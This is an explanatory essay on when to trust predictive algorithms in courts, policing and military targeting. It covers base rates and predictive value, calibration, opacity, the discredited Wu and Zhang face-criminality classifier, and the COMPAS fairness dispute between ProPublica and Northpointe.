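# When to believe a machine's prediction: recidivism scores, predictive policing and military targeting

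## What justifies relying on a prediction

Courts, police forces and armies use statistical systems to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where burglaries will happen next week, or whether a phone's owner belongs to an armed group. Berk (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*, dates the use of such systems in American parole decisions to the 1920s. Many current tools are still short formulas that add up points for age, past convictions and similar facts. Others are machine-learning models, in which a computer works out from past data how the inputs relate to the outcome.

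A judge or an officer can seldom check a machine's prediction when they receive it. Whether they have good grounds to rely on it depends partly on how the system made it and partly on how often predictions of that kind turn out to be right.

### From past records to a decision

Developers of a tool that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial start with records of past defendants: their ages, earlier arrests and current charges, and what happened after their release. The developers want to predict crime, but as *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out, nobody can observe all criminal activity. So they predict a recorded event instead, such as a new arrest, which is called a proxy label. They use the records to build a model, a rule that turns facts about a person into a score, which may be a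 number or a category such as "high risk". Someone then picks a threshold, the score above which the system flags a person. The judge sees the score or the flag and then decides whether to release the defendant.

Things can go wrong at every step. Berk, who has built such tools, lists faults in the records: arrests that stem from racial animus, charges that police inflate to give prosecutors leverage in plea bargaining, and wrong dates of birth. These faults affect the predictions of a model trained on those records. He thinks the data and what officials do with the output usually matter more than the algorithm.

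The choice of proxy label also changes what a tool predicts. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 36 studies that tested sentencing tools against later outcomes. Some of those studies counted any new arrest as reoffending, others a new conviction or a return to prison. Counting arrests can include people who committed no new crime, and all of these measures miss crimes that nobody reports. In counterterrorism, even defining the label is a problem. *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis* (2025) argues that existing ways of defining "terrorist" for a machine are hard to justify, and that machine learning should at most identify particular individuals, not pick out possible terrorists from a general class.

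The records also show developers only what happened after the decision the judge made. They can reveal that a release was a mistake, but they cannot show whether a detention was necessary, because the detained defendant had no chance to reoffend at liberty.

A person is supposed to exercise judgment at the last step. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make that step a formality.

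### How to measure error

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 people for an act that 1,000 of them will commit. The base rate, which is how common the act is in the population, is 1%. The agency's system flags 90% of the people who will commit the act and clears 90% of those who will not.

It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 people who will commit the act and misses 100. Its false negative rate, the share of these people it misses, is 10%. It clears 89,100 of the 99,000 people who will not commit the act and wrongly flags 9,900. Its false positive rate, the share of these people it flags, is also 10%. Of the 10,800 people it flags in total, 900 will commit the act. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people for whom the prediction is right, is about 8%.

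A vendor could truthfully describe this system as 90% accurate, since it classifies 90,000 of the 100,000 people correctly. But a system that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate, because 99,000 of those people should not be flagged.

The flag does carry information. A person who will commit the act is nine times as likely to receive one as a person who will not (90% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds by nine. But the odds started at 1 to 99, and nine times that is only 1 to 11. With the same system and a different population, the result changes completely:

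| Base rate | People flagged, of 100,000 | Rightly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,080 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10,800 | 900 | 8% |
| 10% | 18,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 90% |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the general relation as an equation. With p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

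FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example this is 1/99 × 11 × 0.9 = 0.1. Any three of the quantities determine the fourth, so nobody can choose all four freely.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates what share of the people who fail a lie detector test are deceptive, assuming the test catches half of all deceptive people. If half of the criminal suspects tested are deceptive, 81% of those who fail are deceptive. If one in 1,000 security staff is deceptive, the figure is 0.4%. The Council warns against taking these numbers literally, because they rest on a simplified model of the test, but it expects their orders of magnitude to hold. Over the ranges it examined, the base rate (the share of people tested who are deceptive) affected the results more than the test's accuracy or threshold did. Lowering the threshold catches more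 deceptive people but also flags more truthful ones.

Violence among discharged psychiatric patients has a low base rate. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* reports a five-item screening tool for a group of 13,806 patients. Of the 2,359 who scored below the threshold, 2,353 had no conviction for violence within a year, a success rate above 99%. This rate is less impressive than it sounds, because about 99% of the patients above the threshold had no such conviction either.

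Two other measures assess the scores themselves and do not depend on any one threshold. One is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a person who reoffended, has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1.0 for a perfect ranking, and it is not the share of people classified correctly. In the larger independent studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* lists machine-learning studies of reoffending that report 0.69 to 0.82. These studies tested different populations, often on data from the same source as the training data, so comparing the two ranges is not a fair test of new methods against old ones.

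A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk turn out positive. (Chouldechova uses "calibration" for a related property, that a given score implies the same likelihood of reoffending in every group.) A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* gives the example of a medical model with an AUC of 0.9 that adds ten percentage points to the risk of every low-risk patient. A patient whose true risk is 0.1% is given a risk of 10.1%, so doctors who intervene above 10% would intervene. A well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.78 would not have led to that intervention.

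Only two of the 36 studies in the sentencing review reported calibration. Both were about Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending, and in one the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

### Truth, belief, action and reasons

People arguing about these systems often treat four separate questions as one: whether an output is true, whether anyone is justified in believing it, whether it is enough to act on, and whether anyone owes the affected person reasons.

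"This man is an enemy fighter" is true or false on the day, but nothing a woman does next can confirm or refute the claim that she has a 30% chance of rearrest. Only the record of many people with the same score can provide evidence for or against it. The truth of a prediction is also weak justification for relying on it, since a coin toss would correctly identify some future offenders too.

Epistemic justification means having good enough grounds to believe something, even if the belief turns out to be false. Reliabilism, an influential account by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Computational reliabilism extends this to algorithms, including those whose workings nobody can follow. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) defines reliability here as the probability of forming a true belief, which equals the model's accuracy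 over the relevant set of situations.

Measured reliability depends heavily on which set of cases is chosen. In the invented example, the system is right about 90% of everyone, about 8% of the people it flags and about 99.9% of the people it clears. An official who relies on the 90% figure when assessing a flagged person is using the wrong number. The set also varies with place and time. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* notes that reliability in use is often lower than accuracy on curated test data. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* found that predictions become significantly inaccurate over time if they ignore how long a person has already gone without offending. Validation, which means checking outputs against known outcomes, therefore supports belief only for populations and periods like those checked.

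A judge can hardly do that checking alone. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a division of labour in which experts produce the warrant, through validation, audits and monitoring, and everyone else is entitled to assurance that the warrant exists. The developers and the authorities that use the model bear the burden of showing that it is reliable. This seems right, and it means that a judge can be justified in trusting a score without understanding it, but only if someone has done this work, however sophisticated the model is. Even then, a model can do very well in testing and later fail because the population has changed or because it relied on a misleading pattern, and its track record will reveal this only once outcomes come in.

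Whether to act on a belief depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. Chouldechova cites estimates that in criminal risk assessment a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. If only these costs count, intervention is justified when a person's risk exceeds about 28% at a ratio of 2.6, or about 6% at a ratio of 15. The flagged people in the example have an 8% risk, which falls between these thresholds, so two agencies could agree on every statistic and still disagree about whether to intervene. The National Research Council treats such trade-offs as value judgments, best left to elected officials or people they designate. The decision also depends on the action, since an 8% risk might justify a second look at a file but not a night in a cell.

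Berk adds that a score should be compared with current practice, not perfection, because the alternative to a flawed score is usually flawed human judgment. That is fair, but the comparison requires evidence about both the score and the human judgment. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) observes that in many high-stakes settings it is unclear whether the system or the human is more reliable, and that the answer may differ between a whole population and a group within it. Even a well-grounded belief in a prediction may not settle whether a public authority may use the system. *Epistemology and Politics of AI* (2025) asks whether justification for believing an output carries over to political decisions made with it, and finds a series of problems.

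Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that people who ask why a system turned them down want a justification, not just an account of causes. One of the 9,900 people wrongly flagged in the example gains little from hearing that the system passed its validation. That person needs what Huang and Grote call contestability, meaning information that gives them grounds to demand that the decision be revoked. The burden of finding the error then falls on the affected person. Some legal systems recognise a right to contest certain automated decisions, though how much explanation this requires is in dispute.

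### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to people when they cannot see or follow how it produced an output. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep the method secret. The method may be open to inspection, but the people concerned lack the technical training to understand it. Or the model may be so large and complex that even specialists cannot follow how it works.

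Different kinds of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and an expert witness can help a defendant understand a published formula, but neither makes a large neural network easy to follow. Müller stresses that opacity is a relation between a system and a particular person, so the same tool can be transparent to its vendor and opaque to the defendant. Even a very simple formula can be completely opaque to the defendant if its owner will not release it.

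How much access to a model matters depends on which of the four questions is being asked. If a track record establishes reliability, a closed model can be as credible as an open one. But a person trying to contest a decision has a much harder time without access. Berk replies that the human brain is a black box too, and that judges' stated reasons are often brief and shaped by unconscious bias. Müller grants that people are not very good at explaining themselves, but notes that the demand for justification rises with the stakes and is extremely high in legal decisions.

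### Courts, police forces and armies

The three fields differ in how soon anyone learns whether a prediction was right, who learns it, and whether an error can be undone.

In the courts, it can take years to learn whether a prediction was right. The studies in the review by Fazel and colleagues followed people for six months to more than eleven years. Researchers and correctional agencies can collect the outcomes from official records, but the judge who relied on the score may not learn what happened unless the person returns to court. Even when a higher court shortens a sentence, the person can't get back the time already served.

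A forecast of where crime will happen can be checked much sooner, sometimes within a day, and the police hold the results. But those results are recorded crime, which, as Berk notes, is not the same as crime committed, and a patrol can change both what happens on a street and what gets recorded. If the forecast is wrong, the patrol wastes an hour on a quiet street, but anyone the officers stop there without good cause suffers a greater harm.

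An army that attacks a person because of a score may never learn whether the score was right. The evidence may be under rubble or in territory the army does not control, and the army is often the only party able to investigate its own error. The person attacked cannot contest the decision afterwards, so any check on the score has to come before the strike.

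## The classifier that claimed to see criminality in faces

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, reported that a neural network could tell criminals from non-criminals by their ID photographs. The document combines their original November 2016 paper with a later reply to its critics. The network's AUC was 0.954, far higher than in the studies of sentencing tools described above. Even so, there is no good reason to think it could recognise a criminal, and philosophers have since used the case to debate what makes a machine's output worth believing.

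### The photographs and the test

Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 who had no facal hair or scars. They took 1,126 of these from the web and labelled them non-criminal. They labelled the other 730 criminal. Of those, 330 came from wanted notices from Chinese police, and a city police department supplied the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang cropped every picture to the face and upper neck, converted it to greyscale and evened out the brightness.

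They then trained four classifiers. The best was a convolutional neural network, a model that learns visual patterns directly from the pixels. They split the photographs into ten parts, trained the network on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. The network classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been correct for about 61%. Durán (2025), in the philosophical study *Beyond transparency*, mistakes the AUC for the accuracy and gives the accuracy as about 95%.

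With so few photographs, the network might have memorised quirks of the training pictures. To rule this out, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network. Accuracy fell to about 48%, no better than chance. They concluded that its success with the original labels must come from a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

That is correct, but it doesn't identify the difference. Random labels put police photographs and web photographs into both groups, so they remove every difference between the sets, including differences in how the pictures were taken. Wu and Zhang also added visual noise to mask traces of particular cameras, and accuracy fell to 76.88% at the highest noise level. This is some evidence that camera differences did not explain all of the classifier's accuracy. It doesn't rule out differences in expression, or in who sits for what kind of portrait.

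### What critics found in the photographs and the labels

*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) points out that all the criminals' photographs came from police and all the others came from the web. If the two sets of portraits differ in any consistent way, a network will use the difference. Wu and Zhang had told earlier critics that the criminals' pictures were normal government ID portraits, not mugshots, and that organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the others for their websites. This answers the objection about mugshots but raises another problem, because a man posing for his firm's website has a reason to look agreeable.

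Some critics suspected that the network was detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the non-criminal faces, only a somewhat more relaxed look. They admitted that they had not controlled for such faint expressions. They also had not controlled for social class, because they lacked the data, and guessed that accuracy would drop if they controlled for it.

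Bowyer and colleagues demonstrated how accurate a classifier can appear when its two groups of photographs come from different sources. They trained a simple classifier to separate 1,721 police mugshots in an American collection from 1,721 photographs in a standard face-recognition collection. It was right on 95.86% of the images they had held back for testing. They then gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, whose subjects presumably had few or no convictions, and it labelled 63% of them criminal.

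The demonstration used different photographs from Wu and Zhang's. Scanned mugshots are probably easier to tell from other pictures than ID portraits are, so the demonstration shows only that a difference in source can produce such a result. But Wu and Zhang never ran the equivalent check. Their closest test was to photograph ten male students four times each and run the pictures through their classifiers. They report that the results were consistent more than 83% of the time, but not how many of the students were classified as criminals.

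The labels were also unreliable. Wanted men are only suspects, courts convict some innocent people, and some of the men in the web photographs may have committed undiscovered crimes. In their reply, Wu and Zhang call their acceptance of convictions as the truth "a serious oversight". Bowyer and colleagues even argue that no correct labels exist. They imagine photographs of one man before he has thought of any crime, after he has decided on one, after he has committed it, in prison, and after his release. Labelling every photograph "criminal" assumes that people are born criminals, while changing the label partway through assumes that an intention, an act or a verdict alters the face.

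This is a good argument against treating criminality as a fact about a person that can be read from the face. It does not rule out a weak statistical association, which could arise if, say, poverty affected both how men look and how often courts convict them. Bowyer and colleagues mention a study in which people who saw photographs from a single source guessed slightly better than chance. Its author thought many of the guesses were probably based on context outside the face. To convince Bowyer and colleagues, a researcher would have to test something like identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record.

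### Two accounts of justification

Durán uses the case to compare two answers to the question of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. The first, which he calls transparency, requires that someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at the output, and that the person has reasons to believe it did arrive there in that way. Under the second, computational reliabilism, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and to achieve this its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators". It must tend to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases nobody has tried.

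One of the three types of indicator is technical performance, which covers accuracy, validation, the handling of data and errors, and the past record of similar methods. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiation machine whose badly tested software gave patients overdoses.

Judging a system's scientific practice means checking whether its builders drew on existing knowledge in their field. The drug-search system BenevolentAI, for example, used biomedical research to link genes, diseases and approved drugs. Its users found through these links that the arthritis drug baricitinib might help against COVID-19.

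In the last type, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability, a community debates and replicates a system's results, then accepts or rejects them. After the baricitinib proposal, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The debate helped settle the conditions under which doctors could accept the system's suggestion.

Durán holds that high accuracy is necessary for justified belief but not sufficient. For example, Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well but was wrong about how they move. Researchers can also raise accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings. Durán dismisses work like Wu and Zhang's as "just a bunch of data analysis". They built nothing from criminology, psychology or law into their network, although "criminal" is a category that societies define and redefine.

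Durán's case against transparency is weaker. He says that Wu and Zhang defended the outputs by citing the AUC, which he equates with citing the network's inner functions, and that nobody can justify an output by pointing to the functions that computed it. But anyone can calculate an AUC by comparing scores with labels, without looking inside the network. In Durán's own scheme it belongs under technical performance. Wu and Zhang's mistake looks more like careless reliabilism than misplaced faith in transparency.

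The definition of reliability also needs care. To calm fears about their classifier, Wu and Zhang calculated what a positive result would mean for a Chinese man. They took a crime rate of 0.36% and assumed that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else:

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 4.39%

So even if the network were as accurate as reported, about 96% of the men it flagged would not be criminals. (Wu and Zhang oppose any practical use of it.) Yet about 93% of all its outputs would be true, so under Durán's definition, read literally, we would be justified in believing a flag that is nearly always wrong. A reliabilist can avoid this by judging reliability on the flags alone. A harder problem is that a system may be right nearly always and still make rare but very serious errors. Durán (2026) credits this point to the philosopher Paul Humphreys in *Beyond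 Transparency*, the published version of the study.

### Could an explanation have exposed the error?

Durán concedes in a note that supporters of post-hoc explanation could reply that a second method that accounts for the network's outputs could show that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant in the pictures. Durán puts this more strongly in an earlier draft, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, allowing that such a tool can be used to evaluate whether an algorithm is scientifically sound. Bowyer and colleagues likewise expect that an explanation of the network's outputs would be nonsensical, and hope that the network's creator would then notice the flaw.

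A map of the parts of each picture that influenced the network would make some flaws easy to spot. Critics noticed that some men in the sample portraits wore white collars, and Wu and Zhang answered that they had cropped the collars out before training. If they had not, and the network had relied on the collars, the map would probably have shown it. A trace of image processing spread across the whole picture would be harder to spot, because the map would still highlight some part of a face.

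Wu and Zhang used a separate method to find the regions of the face that best distinguished the two sets of photographs. It picked out the areas around the eyes and mouth, which they then measured. In the "criminal" photographs the upper lip was on average 23.4% more curved, the inner corners of the eyes were 5.6% closer together, and the angle from the nose tip to the corners of the mouth was 19.6% smaller. They took these numbers as a discovery about criminals' faces. Some critics looked at composite faces from the same study and saw the hint of a smile in the non-criminal ones. The analysis usefully gave outsiders something specific to object to, but it made Wu and Zhang more confident.

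Even a perfect explanation of a model may not describe the phenomenon the model predicts. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) compares two situations in which a model's outputs match the phenomenon perfectly and the explanation describes the model perfectly. The phenomenon works differently in each, so a scientist who takes the explanation as a description of the phenomenon is right in one and wrong in the other, with equally good support in both. Likewise, a faithful explanation of the face classifier would describe only the classifier, and finding out whether lip curvature has anything to do with crime would require different photographs. Actual explanation methods are also only approximate, and some have produced reassuring pictures for untrained networks.

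### What the indicators add to validation

Ordinary validation, done properly, would have been enough to signal a problem with the photographs. Testing the network on photographs of men from a third source requires no theory of crime, only a suspicion that the first two sources differ. Any developer should have that suspicion, because accurate models often fail in real settings, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning*.

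The other indicators matter more where the recorded outcomes are misleading. Comparing scores with further convictions cannot show that convictions are a poor measure of crime. Durán discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care these patients had received, and doctors would have read it as their risk under ordinary care. Checking the score against recorded outcomes would have confirmed it, so people needed medical knowledge to see that acting on it could be dangerous.

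Durán says that none of the indicators is decisive and that their relevance varies with the context. He also says he has no complete answer to how people should weigh them or resolve conflicts between them. Social acceptance can also mislead. Another study of criminality in faces, which reported 97% accuracy, passed peer review at a journal with a well-regarded publisher, but one of its authors later told Bowyer and colleagues that the authors had agreed to retract it. The indicators seem most useful for identifying possible problems.

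### When the user and the system disagree

Suppose a doctor chooses one treatment and an opaque system recommends another. The doctor could ask a colleague for reasons but can't question the system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* uses the term "reconciliation problem" for the question of how people should adjust confidence in their own judgement when a system whose reasoning they don't understand contradicts it.

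Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, the judge or the tool. Suppose a judge is right about 700 of 1,000 defendants, a tool is right about 750, and the two disagree about 250. Each answers only yes or no, so one of them must be right in every disagreement. The tool is right in 150 of them and the judge in 100, so a judge who always deferred would do better on average. But if 40 of the disagreements concern women, the judge might be right in 30 of those. The paper therefore objects that reliabilism helps a user only where somebody has shown which of the two is more reliable for cases like the present one. In many high-stakes settings, nobody has shown this.

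A recent reply moves the question from the algorithm to the person and the algorithm together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, start from the idea of complementarity, which a team achieves when it makes smaller errors than either the human or the system alone:

team error < the smaller of (human error, system error)

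They treat past complementarity as one more indicator of reliability. It can help a patient or a manager decide whether to accept what such teams produce, but they acknowledge that it cannot tell the user whom to follow in the current case, since calculating it requires the true outcomes. It is also a relative measure, so a team that is wrong 47% of the time counts as complementary if the human alone is wrong 48% of the time and the system 49%. A gain across all cases can also hide a loss for one group. The reply makes reliabilism more realistic about how people use these systems, but it does not help solve the reconciliation problem.

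### Systems that change after validation

Developers often retrain a model because the population or the way of recording data has changed. Experts then cannot say why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same inputs, a problem that *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* calls update opacity. Two patients with identical symptoms and histories might receive different diagnoses if one is seen before an update and the other after. They can also receive different diagnoses at the same time in two hospitals that retrain their copies on local data.

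The new version may be better overall and still cause trouble. The compatibility score measures the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. If the old version was right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right in 850, but the new one fails in 80 of the original 800, the score is 90%. Users now meet 80 errors in cases where they had learned to trust the system. Research has found that the joint performance of people and AI drops sharply after updates and recovers as people learn how the new version behaves.

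The usual post-hoc explanations do not help much here, because they describe only the current version. Testing the new version shows whether it has improved in general, but the doctor still has two conflicting answers about similar patients. A colleague who changes their mind can usually say why.

A reliabilist can reply that justification applies to a particular version of a system, so each new version must be validated again. Durán already includes maintenance in his definition and treats all claims of reliability as provisional. This answer seems sufficient in principle, though revalidating a model that changes every few days would take a lot of work. A short published formula largely avoids this problem because an expert can compare the old and new versions line by line, although someone can still install a validated formula incorrectly.

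### When opacity does not matter

Another argument is that opacity may be harmless if people have other grounds for the conclusion. Duede (2022) distinguishes the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they establish whether the ideas are true. He uses two cases from the scientific literature to argue that an opaque model can lead scientists to important findings that they can then justify. His argument is narrower than the claim that a good track record makes opacity irrelevant. In a separate paper, he argues that belief in the reliability of deep learning cannot rest simply on the grounds people have for trusting instruments or experts.

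*Of Opaque Oracles* defends something closer to the broader claim. Using the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, it argues that reliance on an opaque system should depend on whether researchers have compellingly established, empirically, that the system is reliable in the context in question. On this view, nobody needs to understand everything the network learned in training.

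Doboszewski and Elder (2026) also side with the reliabilists in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. Astronomers reconstruct images of black holes from sparse, noisy radio data that many different images fit. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. Where such checks exist, the two philosophers see little need to make the method explainable.

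If a score leads detectives to open a file and they then find a witness or stolen goods, the case rests on that evidence, and the model's opacity matters much less. When a judge detains someone because of the score itself, no later evidence replaces it, so the judge has to rely on the tool's record with similar defendants. The face classifier had neither kind of support. Nobody had another way to identify criminals from their faces, and the classifier had been tested only on photographs from the same two collections that supplied its training data.

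## COMPAS: what a reoffending score measures

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the reoffending score with the most disputed track record. Northpointe, a private company now named Equivant, developed the American tool in 1998. Officials had used it on more than a million people by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Most independent evidence about its accuracy comes from people scored in one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, so a court using COMPAS today would need a newer test on its own defendants.

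### What goes in and what comes out

COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them and officials answer the rest from criminal records, as ProPublica's *Machine Bias* describes. Many questions are about past offences. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* cites others about whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs.

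The software groups related answers into subscales and adds these up with the defendant's age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the formula for violent reoffending from the company's documentation. Each w is a weight, and the weights may differ:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

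The company keeps the weights secret, but the formula is a weighted sum derived from years of sociological research, not a modern machine-learning model.

COMPAS then converts the raw score into a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a local population. It labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". A score of 8 therefore means that the defendant's raw score is high for the area, not that the defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending. The current charge doesn't affect the score, so a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier record received a 1.

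Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Other courts and agencies have consulted risk scores when setting bail, passing sentence or granting parole.

### ProPublica's test and the replies

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains its method. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the Broward County sheriff and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

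To compare errors, they used 7,214 people and treated every score of 5 or more as a flag. The results for Black and white defendants were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

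Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

Northpointe replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* repeats this claim. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, reached a similar conclusion from ProPublica's data. The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. Among defendants labelled low-risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. A given score thus meant roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest in both groups, which Chouldechova calls calibration.

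Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed the scales for people supervised after their cases were decided, such as probationers, not for people awaiting trial. The criticism is serious, but it applies more to Broward County than to ProPublica, because ProPublica tested the scores on the people the county was using them on.

They also complained that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores. If only scores of 8 or more count as flags, the false positive rates fall to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them rises from about two to almost three.

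In a further reply, ProPublica pointed out that COMPAS had flagged 59% of Black defendants, though only 51% were arrested again, and 35% of white defendants, though 39% were. This doesn't show that the scores were miscalibrated. If everyone in a group has a 55% risk, a tool that estimates this correctly and flags people above 50% will flag the whole group.

Among Black defendants with no new arrest, the tool had flagged 45% as higher-risk. The same reply wrongly described that figure as the share of higher-risk Black defendants who were misclassified. Of the Black defendants the tool flagged, 37% had no new arrest, compared with 41% of the white defendants it flagged. The two sides were largely arguing about percentages of different groups.

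### Why both sides could be right

The equation from the first section shows that equal predictive value and equal error rates are incompatible here:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rate of new arrests. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags go on to have a new arrest (PPV = 0.6), and it misses 40% of the people who do (FNR = 0.4).

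If the base rate is 50%, the tool correctly flags 300 of the 500 people who will have a new arrest. Since 60% of its flags are correct, it must also wrongly flag 200 of the 500 people who will not, a false positive rate of 40%. If the base rate is 30%, the tool correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who will have a new arrest and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 17%.

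The tool treats the two groups the same way. In Broward County their reoffending rates were 51% and 39%, so a flag that was about equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a version of this result that doesn't depend on a threshold. It requires that a score match the actual frequency of the outcome within each group. It also requires that people who will be arrested again receive the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who will not.

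The reason these requirements conflict takes only a little algebra. Let x be the average score of people who will have a new arrest, and y the average score of those who will not. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group equals its base rate p:

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

This rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x), as long as x is less than 1. If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the same limits apply to approximate fairness, and that the result holds for human decision-makers as well as algorithms.

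Calibration matters more than equal error rates to a judge who wants to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to be arrested again. Error rates matter because they show who is harmed by the mistakes. Chouldechova estimates this harm under a simple policy that gives flagged people longer sentences. If a flag added a year in Broward County, Black defendants who would not have been arrested again would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not have been. Differences in age, sex, charge and number of earlier offences explain part of the gap. Adjusting for them reduces the odds of a wrong flag for Black defendants from 2.6 to 1.7 times the odds for white defendants.

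A county could equalise the false positive rates while keeping flags equally reliable, but Chouldechova calculates that it would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to have a new arrest, instead of 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the reliability of flags differ, for example by using different thresholds for the two groups. But then a court could treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. Berk calls ProPublica's critique far too narrow because it neglected such trade-offs, and thinks politics has to settle them. He's right that statistics can't settle them, but a legislature would need to see ProPublica's figures to decide.

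Calibration by race also doesn't guarantee calibration by sex. ProPublica found that 61% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, but only 48% of women. Northpointe sold a version for women that Broward County didn't use. A judge who read a woman's high score as if it were a man's would have overestimated her risk, which is a factual error rather than a dispute over fairness. Chouldechova notes that in early studies of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool for people under federal supervision, scores appeared calibrated by race but not by sex.

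### How accurate the scores were

In ProPublica's data, COMPAS classified about 65% of defendants correctly, compared with 55% for simply predicting that nobody would be arrested again. It was worse at predicting violence. Only 20% of the people it flagged for violence were later arrested for a violent crime, although that was still higher than the 11% among everyone tested.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested whether untrained people could predict reoffending as well as COMPAS. Online participants read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants that gave their sex, age and criminal history, and predicted who would reoffend within two years. When their predictions were pooled in groups, participants were right about 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, a difference that Dartmouth reports as statistically insignificant.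 A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which uses 137 inputs.

Dressel concluded that courts should question whether to use such tools at all. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, saw the same results as a success for the software, because it beat individual participants and did as well as groups of 20. The comparison with individuals is more relevant to a courtroom, where a judge usually decides alone. But the software beat them only narrowly, since their average accuracy was 62%.

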